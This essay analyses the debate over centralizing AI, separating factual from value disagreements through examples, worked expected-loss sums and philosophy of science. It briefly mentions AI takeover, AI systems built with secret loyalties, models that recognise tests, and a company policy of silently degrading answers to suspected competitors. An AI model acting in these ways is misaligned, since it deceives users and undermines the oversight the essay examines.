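# Which Disputes over Centralizing AI Are About Facts and Which Are About Values

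## What is disputed, and how to tell a factual disagreement from a disagreement of values

The debate over centralizing artificial intelligence is about how many people or organizations should control the most capable AI systems, and which ones. Some argue that a few closely supervised developers, or a government, should control them, because a system that could help someone engineer a virus, or could escape its makers' control, is safer when closely guarded. Others argue that many developers and ordinary users should have them, because a small group with sole control could come to rule everyone else.

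A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters set during training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Companies that keep their weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, sell access over the internet and can watch for abuse, refuse requests or cut off customers. If they published a model's weights, they would permanently lose these powers over it, because they could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

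The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and partly about values, such as how much danger a free society should tolerate. The distinction matters because research can narrow a factual disagreement but may not narrow a disagreement of values at all.

### Four arrangements with one name

Centralization, in the widest sense, is any arrangement that puts the development, release or control of advanced AI in fewer hands, and decentralization is the opposite. At least four quite different arrangements count as centralization, and a person can want one while fearing another.

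The most drastic is a single project, in which a country or an alliance merges all its frontier development into one organization, probably in close partnership with its government. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

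Government licensing leaves many developers in business but gives a public authority the final decision on what they release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version modeled on the US aviation regulator in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism.

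Restricted access means limiting who may use a model, and for what. A developer can do this by keeping the weights private, filtering requests or withholding the model. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. The policy angered many researchers, and Anthropic reversed it after the criticism.

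Market concentration can happen without anyone deciding on it, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars and few can afford it. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate power for this reason. He thinks open-weight models only shift the power toward whoever owns the most chips. Hadshar and Davidson point out that high costs favor fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, two projects can split the revenue and both still cover their costs.

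These arrangements can also cause one another. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In their view, licensing concentrates the market. Amodei attributes the concentration to the economics of computing instead, and says Anthropic has backed policies that slow the frontier companies and favor their smaller rivals. This is a disagreement about cause and effect, which could in principle be tested by looking at industries that already have licensing.

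### The positions as their holders put them

The argument intensified in the summer of 2026, when two open letters appeared within four days of each other. On July 24 a group of technology companies released Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), while some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. By early August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed. On economic grounds, they argue that open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one, and keep customers from being locked into a single supplier. On safety, they admit that developers cannot control a model once it is released and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates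 single points of failure. They add that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

Mark Zuckerberg gave the fullest statement of this side in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on August 10. He relies on a balance of power for safety. He argues that if only one person had a superhumanly capable lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but he expects justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. Because people's values conflict, he thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, so he would rather have many systems, serving many people, check one another. Governments would get early access to new models to harden critical systems, but would not delay the models' release.

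In his more guarded essay, Konwinski grants that advanced AI could enable biological weapons and "other civilizational dangers", and he does not ask for openness at all costs. He objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and what research is allowed. He wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier independently.

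Anthropic answered the open-weights letter within days. Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customer control. He disputed the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years at best. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

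The other letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, initially had 1,224 signatories, all employees of the frontier companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the request is limited and does not ask anyone to slow down.

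None of these people asks for a single project. Zuckerberg argues against the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". It is fair to criticize that idea, but Amodei doesn't hold it. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he worries AI cannot safely be entrusted fully to governments or to companies, and he wants checks on both.

The camps also overlap. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and endorsed the pacing letter, which Meta's chief scientist also signed. Tim Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, explains that both letters can attract the same people because the open-weights letter is about spreading customizable models through the economy, while the pacing letter is about managing the few most advanced systems. He likes neither, since he thinks the pacing framework could make a few companies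 indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is hard to classify for a different reason. In April, he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that power held by people in a decentralized way is much better than power held by a few companies, but that he could imagine periods of trading "some empowerment for more resilience". *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August he said he worried about people so frightened of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley interprets this as a dig at Amodei. Two people who value liberty equally might still want very different laws if one puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand, so the disagreement could be about facts even though Altman's remark sounds like one about values.

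### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude helps separate factual disputes from disputes over values. It opens his book *Ethics and Language* (1944) and is central to his account of ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of them wants the conflict resolved, as when a couple remember different wedding dates. They disagree in attitude when their desires, plans or preferences cannot all be satisfied and at least one of them wants to bring these into line. For example, a couple may want to dine together, but one wants music and the other wants quiet. They can disagree about where to go even if they agree on all the facts about the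 restaurants.

People can disagree about facts, about values, or about both. Two medical researchers may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment works. Or they may agree that two treatments would work, each for a different disease, but disagree about which disease should get the money. Most moral and political arguments involve both kinds of disagreement. Stevenson's example is a wage dispute. The union wants higher pay and the company does not, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford.

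Stevenson thought attitudes played the main role in disputes that involve both beliefs and attitudes. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his paper "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to a dispute and whether it has ended. Science can normally settle the disagreement in belief, which often softens the disagreement in attitude, but people who agree on all the facts may still have opposing attitudes.

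We can therefore test a disagreement by asking whether the two parties would still disagree if they accepted all the same facts. If they would, at least part of the disagreement is about values; otherwise it is factual. People can use this test without accepting Stevenson's further theory that moral language mainly expresses attitudes. Those who believe moral questions have true answers would only add that one of the parties is mistaken about them. The test is harder to apply when a word such as "dangerous" both describes and evaluates. Attitudes can also influence beliefs, as Stevenson noted, when people believe what they would like to be true. Nobody can give two people all the same facts, so in practice one looks for a crux, a claim that would change a person's conclusion if the person changed their mind about it.

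Much of the exchange between the open-weights signatories and Amodei is factual by this test. Evidence can settle whether broad access helps defenders or attackers more, and Anthropic calls for "rigorous pre-release testing" in its reply to find out. If the tests showed that broad access helps defenders more, much of Amodei's objection would no longer hold.

Konwinski's complaint about the degraded answers concerns values. He says the trouble with Anthropic's policy was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He could still object if the policy had worked perfectly and harmed no honest researcher, because he objects to the unaccountable power itself, however well it is used. No study of the policy's effects would answer that objection.

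Zuckerberg and Amodei's disagreement about biological weapons involves both facts and values. Zuckerberg notes that bad actors have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done serious harm with them. He says policy should change if harmful examples begin to appear. Amodei would test before release rather than wait for examples. Part of their disagreement comes from different guesses about how likely a first attack is and how bad it would be. But two people who agreed on those guesses could still disagree about whether to accept the risk of waiting.

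### The break-even ratio

To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose Ada and Ben agree that centralizing AI would cut the chance that misuse or loss of control causes a catastrophe from 5% to 2%. They also agree that it would raise the chance of an entrenched tyranny from 1% to 3%.

Count the catastrophe as a loss of 1 unit and the tyranny as a loss of *r* units, so that *r* says how many times worse than the catastrophe a person judges tyranny to be. The expected loss is each probability times its loss, added up:

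- without centralization: 0.05 + 0.01*r*
- with centralization: 0.02 + 0.03*r*

If centralizing AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by 2, it gives the smaller loss when 0.03 is greater than 0.02*r*, where *r* is how many times as bad tyranny seems compared with catastrophe. The break-even ratio is 0.03 divided by 0.02, or 1.5. Someone who thinks tyranny is more than 1.5 times as bad as catastrophe would therefore prefer not to centralize.

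If Ada thinks the two outcomes are equally bad, her expected loss is 0.06 without centralization and 0.05 with it, so she favors centralization. If Ben thinks tyranny is twice as bad, perhaps because it might last for centuries, his expected loss is 0.07 without centralization and 0.08 with it, so he opposes it. They disagree about centralization even though they both accept every fact in the example.

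Now suppose Ada and Ben use equal weights, so that *r* is 1 for both, but disagree about one probability. Ada still thinks centralizing would raise the risk of tyranny from 1% to 3%. Ben has read more about how governments use emergency powers and thinks the risk would rise to 5%. His break-even ratio is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. His *r* of 1 is above that, so he opposes centralizing, which has an expected loss of 0.07, compared with 0.06 for not centralizing.

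The two disputes look the same from the outside, because in both Ada talks about pandemics, Ben talks about dictators, and each may suspect the other of not caring enough. Good evidence about how institutions behave could lead them to agree in the dispute where they assign equal weights. Where they assign equal probabilities, it could do so only by changing those probabilities.

The further a person's weighting of tyranny against catastrophe is from this ratio, the stronger the evidence needed to change their mind. For the same 3-point cut in catastrophic risk, someone who judges tyranny ten times as bad as the catastrophe would accept centralization only if it raised the risk of tyranny by less than 0.3 points. It is hard to imagine research on institutions precise enough to establish that. For someone whose weight is close to 1.5, a modest finding in either direction could be decisive.

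The sum omits the benefits that either policy might forgo. It treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a large chance of a small one, which people with different attitudes to risk will dispute. It also counts tyranny only if tyranny comes about, so it leaves out objections like Konwinski's.

### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson offer no such figures, but their comparison of one Western AGI project with several is among the most careful treatments of the most drastic form of centralization. They compare the two arrangements on racing, information security and the concentration of power. The several projects could still be strictly regulated, and might even need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model, so a supporter of licensing can accept their whole argument.

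Racing is the pressure to move fast and skimp on safety to keep a rival from getting ahead. A single Western project would reduce this pressure among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also restrain racing without a merger, and competitors have reasons to scrutinize one another's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would leave room to slow down at the critical moment. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to hold the United States back. A big project would also bring bureaucracy, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

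Information security here mainly means preventing the theft of model weights. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more government help. It would also be a more valuable target, so it would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. The authors think centralizing is more likely to protect weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the motive to try harder.

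They are much less torn about power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose malpractice, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government. These conditions would make a coup easier, including one that used AI systems built with secret loyalties. The project's designers could include safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But these safeguards would be easier to abandon because they would depend on policy rather than on the need to survive competition.

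They conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They list the main ways they could be wrong, and most are factual.

| What they are unsure of | Fact or weight |
|---|---|
| Whether several projects could guard their weights well enough | Fact |
| Whether regulation could restrain racing among Western developers | Fact |
| How much China would speed up in response | Fact |
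| Whether anyone can design checks that would hold a single project | Fact, about institutions |
| Whether centralization is coming anyway | Fact |
| Whether good versions of either arrangement are politically attainable | Fact, once people agree on what "good" means |
| Whether AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technologies outweighs concentrated power | Both: the probabilities are facts, the badness of each outcome is a weight |

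They also ask a question outside that list, which is whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Once the probabilities are given, the answer depends only on how heavily one weighs each outcome. They do not claim to resolve the question, and call the trade-offs "really hard".

The break-even ratio shows how much of their verdict depends on fact. They expect centralizing to do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover, mainly because they think China would respond by racing harder. If the reduction is close to zero, so is the break-even ratio, and almost anyone who minds tyranny at all should oppose the single project. Their opposition therefore depends on their guesses about China and about whether ordinary regulation could handle most of the racing at home, and doesn't require an unusual horror of tyranny.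 They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their peers do. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher, and that a longer American lead would reduce it, could share all their values and still favor the single project.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that the gap between good and bad versions of each arrangement is much wider than the gap between one project and several. They would rather see work on designs that avoid the worst of both. For example, they suggest a central project that only trains and safety-tests the basic models, and must share near-frontier versions with private companies that adapt them and sell access.

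## Whether "dangerous capability" can be defined without a value judgment

Amodei's licensing proposal would let a government block a model that failed a test for one of four dangers. Somebody would first have to decide what counts as failing. If measurements alone could define "dangerous capability", that decision would be technical, and a dispute over whether a model was too dangerous to release would be factual. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such terms can be defined this way.

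### Thick concepts

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is the usual example, because calling an act cruel condemns it, but only acts of a certain kind can be cruel. "Bad" and "wrong" are thin, because they are used to condemn but describe very little. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*.

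Separabilists hold that a thick concept splits into a description and an evaluation. Stevenson, who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, held a view of this kind, as did R. M. Hare. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* explains that, on this view, calling an act cruel means roughly that it has certain purely descriptive features and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them. If "dangerous" works the same way, two people can agree on what a model does before arguing about how to judge it.

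Williams, John McDowell and Hilary Putnam denied that such concepts can be split into a neutral description and a value judgment. The word "lewd" illustrates McDowell's argument. If it could be split, some neutral description would fit exactly the things people call lewd, and an outsider with no feel for the sexual morality behind the word could use that description to apply it correctly to new cases. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, because seeing what lewd things have in common requires understanding why people object to them. He concluded that there is no such neutral description.

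Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, tried to find the descriptive part of "cruel" and failed. "Cruel" does not mean "causing deep suffering", because surgeons caused terrible pain before anesthesia and were not normally cruel. And someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

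Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied that an evaluation can guide how we apply a word and still be a separate part of its meaning. They define a courageous act as, roughly, a good act in which someone accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and which is good for that reason. An outsider who doesn't know which goals are good can't apply this definition, so McDowell could be right about the outsider and still be wrong that the word's meaning can't be split into description and evaluation.

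Pekka Väyrynen goes further and argues that the overall verdict isn't part of the meaning of a word like "chaste". Speakers who call someone chaste usually take it for granted that chastity is good, but a listener can refuse to go along. Someone can sensibly leave open whether Isolde is chaste and still deny that sexual restraint does her any credit. The linguistic evidence is mixed, though, since calling an act "cruel and not bad in any way for it" sounds like a contradiction. Hare had made a similar point with a story about a boy who hit a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher called this rude, the boy agreed with a grin, and Hare took him to accept the description without the criticism. Putnam answered that the boy might well have thought rudeness wrong but believed his classmate had earned it.

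"Dangerous" looks much like Elstein and Hurka's "courageous". A dangerous capability makes some harm more likely, so identifying one requires a view about what counts as harm. Väyrynen can accept this, since he allows a word's meaning to contain a smaller value judgment of that sort. Whether the danger is worth accepting is a separate question. Zuckerberg could agree that a model is dangerous in exactly Amodei's sense and still want Meta to release it, much as people accept that cars are dangerous and still sell them.

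The judgment about harm is a bigger obstacle for some dangers than for others. McDowell's outsider could probably learn to recognize models that help people make smallpox, because nearly everyone counts mass death as a harm. The outsider would do much worse with "harmful manipulation". The same persuasive skill would serve a vaccination campaign and a propaganda ministry, and distinguishing them requires a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

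### Two published thresholds

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

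The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

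| Choice | OpenAI's biological threshold | The EU's "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm, and what kind | Anyone's; death, grave injury or economic damage | The EU market and public; includes damage to fundamental rights |
| Compared with what | The tools available in 2021 | The most advanced models of the day |
| At what level | "Meaningful" help to a novice, toward harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A "significant" impact, with capability presumed above 10^25 operations |

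None of these choices follows from a measurement. Suppose a model helped a government find and jail its critics. This might kill few people and do little economic damage, so it could fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm, while a European regulator could cite fundamental rights. The model would also pass all four of Amodei's tests. He has a reason to keep the list short, since officials who could block a model for its political effects would have the discretion he wants to deny them. Still, someone who fears tyranny more than a pandemic can object to these definitions before any model is tested.

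The choice of baseline can matter even more. Suppose that each new model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 2 percentage points, and that a rule forbids any model that raises it by more than 5. If each model is compared with what was available the day before, no model ever fails, and after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points. If each is compared with what was available on a fixed date, the third model fails, but the rule will eventually forbid a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download. A developer deciding on one release has reason to ask what that release adds, while a government worried about the total danger has reason to ask how much has changed since a fixed date, such as 2021.

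### The same model behind two kinds of release

A capability is a property of the model, but its danger also depends on who can use the model and how. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) build the thresholds in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* around this point. They wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Z.AI helped write rules that are stricter for open releases, even though it releases its own models' weights.

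Tse and colleagues judge a release on four things: where and how people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the damage. A company that keeps its weights private can assess the model as it intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place. For an open release, Tse and colleagues want testers to assess the most that a well-resourced team could get the model to do after retraining it. One such team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, so ordinary users don't need the team's skill. An open-weight model should therefore cross a threshold for malicious use at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

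Most of the argument for a lower threshold for models with downloadable weights is factual, though it can look like a preference for caution over openness. Suppose a society will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. A model scoring 70 on some test might produce that chance when people can reach it only through a monitored service, while a model scoring 50 might produce it when anyone can download the weights. The two thresholds then differ although the tolerated risk is the same. Someone who disputes the lower threshold can argue that safeguards on closed models fail more often than Tse and colleagues suppose, which researchers can check. The threshold can also change while the model stays the same. If companies that make DNA to order screened every request, for example, the threshold might rise above a model that had exceeded it.

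The value judgments come in with the 1%. Tse and colleagues sort releases into green, yellow and red zones, which they call "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable", but no test of a model measures acceptability. They recommend a holistic judgment of the four considerations and give no formula for combining them. They acknowledge that people with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

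Their choice of harms is also open to dispute. They keep thresholds for large-scale persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in its framework in 2025 and left to its other policies. They leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it does so, and they promise to add it if evidence appears. A more worried author with the same evidence could have placed the burden of proof on the other side, listing loss of control until evidence showed that open release made no difference.

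### When a test can be wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner explained why questions about the burden of proof involve values. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Since the badness of a mistake is an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments when doing science, not only when choosing what to study. He wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting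 or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

A test for dangerous capabilities can make two mistakes. It can raise a false alarm over a harmless model, or it can miss a dangerous one. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 really are dangerous, and a test with two possible pass marks:

- the strict mark misses 1 dangerous model and flags 27 harmless ones
- the lenient mark misses 4 dangerous models and flags 9 harmless ones

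If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of *m*, the total loss is *m* + 27 under the strict mark and 4*m* + 9 under the lenient one. The two totals are equal when *m* is 6. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose the strict mark, for a loss of 37 rather than 49. Someone who thinks it is only three times as bad should choose the lenient one, for a loss of 21 rather than 30. These two people could agree on every figure in the example and still disagree about whether a particular model had failed. A test that made fewer mistakes of both kinds would reduce the number of models they disagree about.

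Developers have already had to make this choice. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies chose to risk a false alarm rather than wait for proof, which would have raised the risk of a miss. Bengio and colleagues add that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes misses more likely whatever pass mark a company chooses.

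In an older case, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition software to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photos. The software produced false matches, 40% of them people of color, and the ACLU concluded that police should not use it. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the required confidence lower than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) argues that the two sides also meant different things by protecting people. Amazon was thinking of what it had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU was thinking of the public, who had agreed to nothing, so correcting the setting would not have resolved that part of the dispute.

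Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known answer to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. We might be sure enough of its safety to give it to pet monkeys, but not to children. No single standard of proof suits both uses, and the scientist may not know how the batch will be used.

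Jeffrey's answer fits AI releases well. Suppose testers report an 8% probability that a model would meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. If a miss is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, restricting the model makes sense when the probability is above 1/(1 + *m*). For a model behind a monitored service, a miss might be 9 times as bad, because the developer can still cut users off. The cutoff is then 10%, so the 8% risk doesn't justify restricting the model. If the weights are downloadable, nobody can recall them, so a miss might be 19 times as bad. That lowers the cutoff to 5%, and restriction is justified. If the testers had reported only "dangerous" or "not dangerous", they would have chosen one cutoff for everyone, and their verdict would have been wrong for one of the two releases.

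Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 8% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 8%, which still requires a value judgment. This argument seems too quick, because a person can be 8% confident of something without first accepting a second hypothesis about their own confidence.

A more practical objection is that testers make many choices before they have any probability to report. Before Heather Douglas renewed the case against keeping values out of science in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she wrote about studies of the pollutant dioxin in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks a false alarm, while calling it healthy risks a miss, and pathologists have to choose before anyone does any statistics. People who grade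 a model's answers about virology face the same kind of borderline case. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

Douglas also limits the role of values. They may affect how much evidence we ask for, but they are not evidence about the world. Someone who dreads concentrated power may reasonably demand strong proof before agreeing to restrict a model, but that dread is no reason to believe the model is harmless.

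### Replacing the label with a measurement

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has studied a similar problem in research on happiness and health. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical claim in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim, and so is "Open release spreads dangerous capabilities."

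Ernest Nagel, an earlier philosopher of science, wanted scientists to measure things without endorsing value judgments. In Alexandrova's reconstruction, his proposal turns a mixed claim into a conditional one. A claim about AI might then be that if a dangerous capability is one that raises the share of biology graduates who can complete a certain laboratory procedure by at least 10 percentage points over an internet search, this model has one. People with opposite politics could run that experiment together and accept the result.

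Alexandrova objects that the conditional doesn't remove the value judgment, because someone still has to choose which definition goes after the "if". Philosophers or voters can't make the choice once and hand it to the scientists, since similar choices recur throughout the research. Here, testers would have to decide how long the graduates get, which steps count, and whether a nearly correct result is a success. She adds that scientists' knowledge often makes them better judges of such things. A virologist who knows where amateurs usually get stuck has a better idea than most people of what "meaningful" help would be.

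Alexandrova therefore keeps mixed claims and proposes rules for handling them. Researchers should state the value judgments behind their measures and check whether the result holds when those judgments change. If it doesn't, they should put the choice to both experts and the people it affects. Britain's statistics office did something like this between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public what its measure of national well-being should include. Alexandrova admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work.

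Checking whether a result holds under different definitions seems the most useful of these for AI, because it shows when the choice between them doesn't matter. If a model gives novices no measurable help compared with either the tools of 2021 or those of last week, hardly anyone will call it dangerous in biology. If it raises their chance of success from almost zero to about half on both comparisons, few will deny that it is dangerous. When the two comparisons give different results, people at least know that they disagree about the baseline, and there is no obvious reason to let the company that made the model choose it.

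Replacing the label in this way can make disputes about biological or cyber capabilities mostly factual, because the parties already agree about the harm and differ mainly over levels and errors. It helps much less in disputes about persuasion or political control, where the parties disagree about what the harm is.

Anyone with the records can apply the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations without a view about harm. But as developers learn to get more out of each operation, a model below that threshold can come to do what once took a model above it. A fixed measure also covers only the dangers people foresaw when they set it. If McDowell is right that dangerous things have nothing in common except what we fear from them, no list of measurements will keep up with new cases, and testers will still need to be able to call something dangerous before anyone has found a way to measure it.

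## The objection that centralized control is domination even when it goes well

Someone could agree with every danger threshold a government sets, trust the government to apply them honestly, and still object to it having the final say. Konwinski's complaint about Anthropic's degraded answers was this kind of objection, and it wasn't included in the break-even sum.

Philosophers in the republican tradition have developed the objection most fully. They hold that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. They call this condition domination and its absence non-domination.

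### The kindly master

The best-known modern republicans are the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosophers Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett. They trace the idea to ancient Rome, where a free person was someone without a master. Their standard example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave has a good deal of freedom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out some odd results of the view that freedom is the absence of interference. A slave with a kind master would be freer than a slave with a cruel one, and he would become freer still as he learned to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans say that his life has improved but he is no freer, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not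 its mere incidents—that I hated".

The same entry gives a political version. An empire may leave a colony mostly alone, and after a successful revolt the colony's own government may pass more laws than the empire did. If freedom were only non-interference, independence would have made the colonists less free. Joseph Priestley thought Britain held its American colonies in servitude even though it governed them lightly, because Britain could use the same power that took one penny from them to take all they had.

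*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) explains the difference with a metaphor from Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference. Berlin thought a choice was free if all its doors were open, including doors the person didn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut them at will.

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) defines the idea more exactly, saying that a person is free in making a choice insofar as nobody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with it on purpose. The holder of such a power can be a person or an organized group, and interferes by removing an option, penalizing it, threatening to do so, or deceiving the chooser about it. Anthropic's abandoned policy would count as interference on this definition, because users would have thought they were getting the model's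 normal answers. A company that could adopt such a policy at will, but never did, would still have power over its users.

Power can be controlled even when its holder has some discretion. In an example of Pettit's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice. If she asks for it sooner and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is acting on her terms. Republican theorists disagree about what control requires in politics. Lovett thinks power is controlled if effective, publicly known rules reliably limit it. Pettit thinks the people subject to the power must share in controlling it. Neither thinks the power holder's goodwill is enough. A regulator that strictly followed published rules, which citizens had no part in making, could satisfy Lovett but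 not Pettit.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit uses "uncontrolled" as a description and warns against reading it as "unjust", so two people can find out whether a power is uncontrolled before they agree on whether it is bad. He makes a value judgment when he says which kinds of domination clearly matter, namely those that threaten basic liberties. These liberties are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as speaking their minds, moving house or making contracts.

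Pettit expects the list of basic liberties to change with technology. Losing access to one chatbot hardly threatens a basic liberty while others are for sale. But if most paid work came to require a frontier model, losing access to all of them might be as serious as losing the right to make contracts.

### The argument against a single project

The argument applies most directly to a single AGI project:

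1. People are unfree to the extent that somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their basic liberties, even if that power goes unused.
2. Good intentions do not control power. Something outside the holder's own will has to limit it.
3. Whoever directed a project with by far the most capable AI could interfere in almost anyone's basic liberties.
4. Nobody outside the project could reliably stop them.
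5. The project would therefore make almost everyone less free, however well its directors behaved.
6. Making people unfree in this way is bad in itself, so it counts against the project whatever good the project does.

A record of good outcomes doesn't refute this argument. Ten years of cured diseases and fair treatment would show how the directors had used their power, but not that anyone could have stopped them from using it differently. Evidence can still refute the argument by showing that the directors would have less power than it assumes, or that outsiders could stop them.

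The domination objection is a reason against centralization, but other reasons might outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats freedom from domination as one good among several. Children are inevitably subject to their parents' power, but we give children legal rights rather than abolish families.

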